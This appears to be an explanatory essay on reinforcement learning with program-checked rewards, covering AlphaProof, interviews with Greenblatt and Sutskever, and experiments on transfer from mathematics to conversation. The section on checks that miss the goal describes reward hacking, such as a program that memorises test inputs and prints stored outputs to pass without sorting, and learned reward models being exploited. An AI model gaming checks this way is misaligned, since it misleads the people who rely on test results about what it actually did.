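In mathematics, automatic checking can turn a small amount of human work into a large amount of training data. AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs, a thousand for every human proof it started from. At 15 minutes per proof, experts would have needed 25 million hours to judge them. Silver and Sutton argue that training data has to keep improving as the agent gets stronger, which a fixed dataset cannot do. A proof checker makes this possible because it is as reliable on a proof that no mathematician would have thought of as on a textbook exercise.

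Training on rewards that a program can check can take a system beyond human judgement. AlphaZero, which was trained on the result of each game, discovered strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. It surpassed players' judgement of what makes a good move as well as their skill at finding one. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

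Language models have since made breakthroughs in mathematics. In his interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel takes these as a sign of how fast progress can be where a program can check the work. Models have settled specific questions, for example by finding a counterexample to a conjecture, but as far as Patel knows, they haven't come up with anything like group theory. A program can check a proof, but it can't determine whether a new concept is worth having. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sees a continuum between settling specific questions and inventing new concepts, and expects models to keep moving along it.

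Experiments on smaller models suggest that this training often makes existing abilities more reliable instead of adding new ones. After mathematics training, Cheng and colleagues' models were usually more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but with 1,024 tries they often solved fewer of the mathematics problems than they had before it. However, on a planning task that the 14-billion-parameter model almost always failed before training, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

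The researchers also compared the strategies in each model's solutions. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of those strategies may be new to the model, but one that the original model rarely uses could easily be absent from 16 responses.

### Goals without a check, and checks that miss the goal

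No program can tell whether a condolence letter is tactful. Attempts to extend checked rewards beyond mathematics and code have mostly kept to similar tasks. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that earlier extensions used answers of about ten words. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns a pair of open-ended responses into a multiple-choice question, so a program can check which one the model picked. But something still has to decide which response is better, which is difficult for a condolence letter.

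Even where a check exists, it may test less than people care about. If a suite tests a sorting function on three lists, a program that recognises those lists and prints stored results passes every test without sorting anything. A mathematics answer can be right by luck or through two errors that cancel. *What Broke & Why* says a learned reward model is easier to exploit than a fixed program. This seems right, since a learned model can give bad outputs high scores by accident, while a fixed program has only the gaps its author left. Hidden tests can close some of those gaps, but somebody has to write them.

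A proof checker leaves the least room for undeserved reward because it examines every step, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives a language model used as a checker as an example of a noisy or biased verifier. Laboratories that use one lose most of the advantage over a reward model.

### People choose what to practise

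In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder contrasts this kind of training with pretraining. Sutskever says nobody had to think about which data to use for pretraining, because "that answer was everything", but people have to choose what to train on in reinforcement learning. He has heard that "all the companies have teams that just produce new RL environments".

He suspects that these teams, perhaps without meaning to, take inspiration from the public tests they want a new model to do well on. Combined with poor generalisation, that could explain why models did well on tests but made silly mistakes in ordinary use. He compares the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes a worse programmer than one who practised for 100. Patel responds that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers".

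Training on rewards that a program can check can rely more heavily on human knowledge than pretraining did, even though it needs far fewer human labels. Pretraining used whatever people happened to have written, whereas people who build an environment decide what the model practises, which tools it has, and what counts as success. This is close to Rogers's complaint about engineers who collect examples for each pattern they want a model to learn.

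An advantage of the environments is that a good check specifies a goal rather than a solution, as the definition of checkmate does. But goals have to be specified one at a time. Patel told Greenblatt he thinks human expert data underlies most current progress in AI. Greenblatt expects companies to keep producing small, checkable AI research tasks, such as training a tiny model to a given loss as fast as possible. He expects the skill to transfer to full-scale research, and describes the likely transfer as "pretty good, but not amazing".

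### Whether the gains carry over to open-ended tasks

If training on mathematics also made a model better at conversation, laboratories would need much less human feedback. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of one 4-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward model came from the Skywork project, so it had been trained on preference data. AI judges scored the two conversation tests.

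| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Gains on checkable problems carried over to conversation. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's score from 4.3 to 29.9 on one conversation test and from 26.5 to 64.2 on the other, but these scores were still well below those achieved with a reward model and chat prompts. More checkable data didn't help, as another model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects scored 30.3 and 65.0. By contrast, with chat prompts and the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8 to 46.4 to 61.2 as the number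 of prompts increased from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,000, although the larger sets also meant longer training.

The transfer in the other direction is more surprising. Training on chat prompts, with replies scored by a reward model that was never given a correct answer, improved mathematics and code about as much as training with the program did. Training with the program did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, 14.3% to 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model has learned something about correctness from people's preferences. It is also possible that a base model this small has a lot of ability that almost any sensible reward will bring out. If so, the result may not hold for models that have already had extensive training.

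An AI judge, rather than people, scored these conversations, and it could favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. When a second judge from a different company rescored three of the models, the gap on AlpacaEval shrank from about 30 points to about 12, but the chat-trained model still came first. Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training moved a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, which is another reason not to count on transfer.

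Yin and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics, with rewards checked by a program, and then on chat, with a reward model. It scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than either stage achieved alone, though the second stage also doubled the amount of training.
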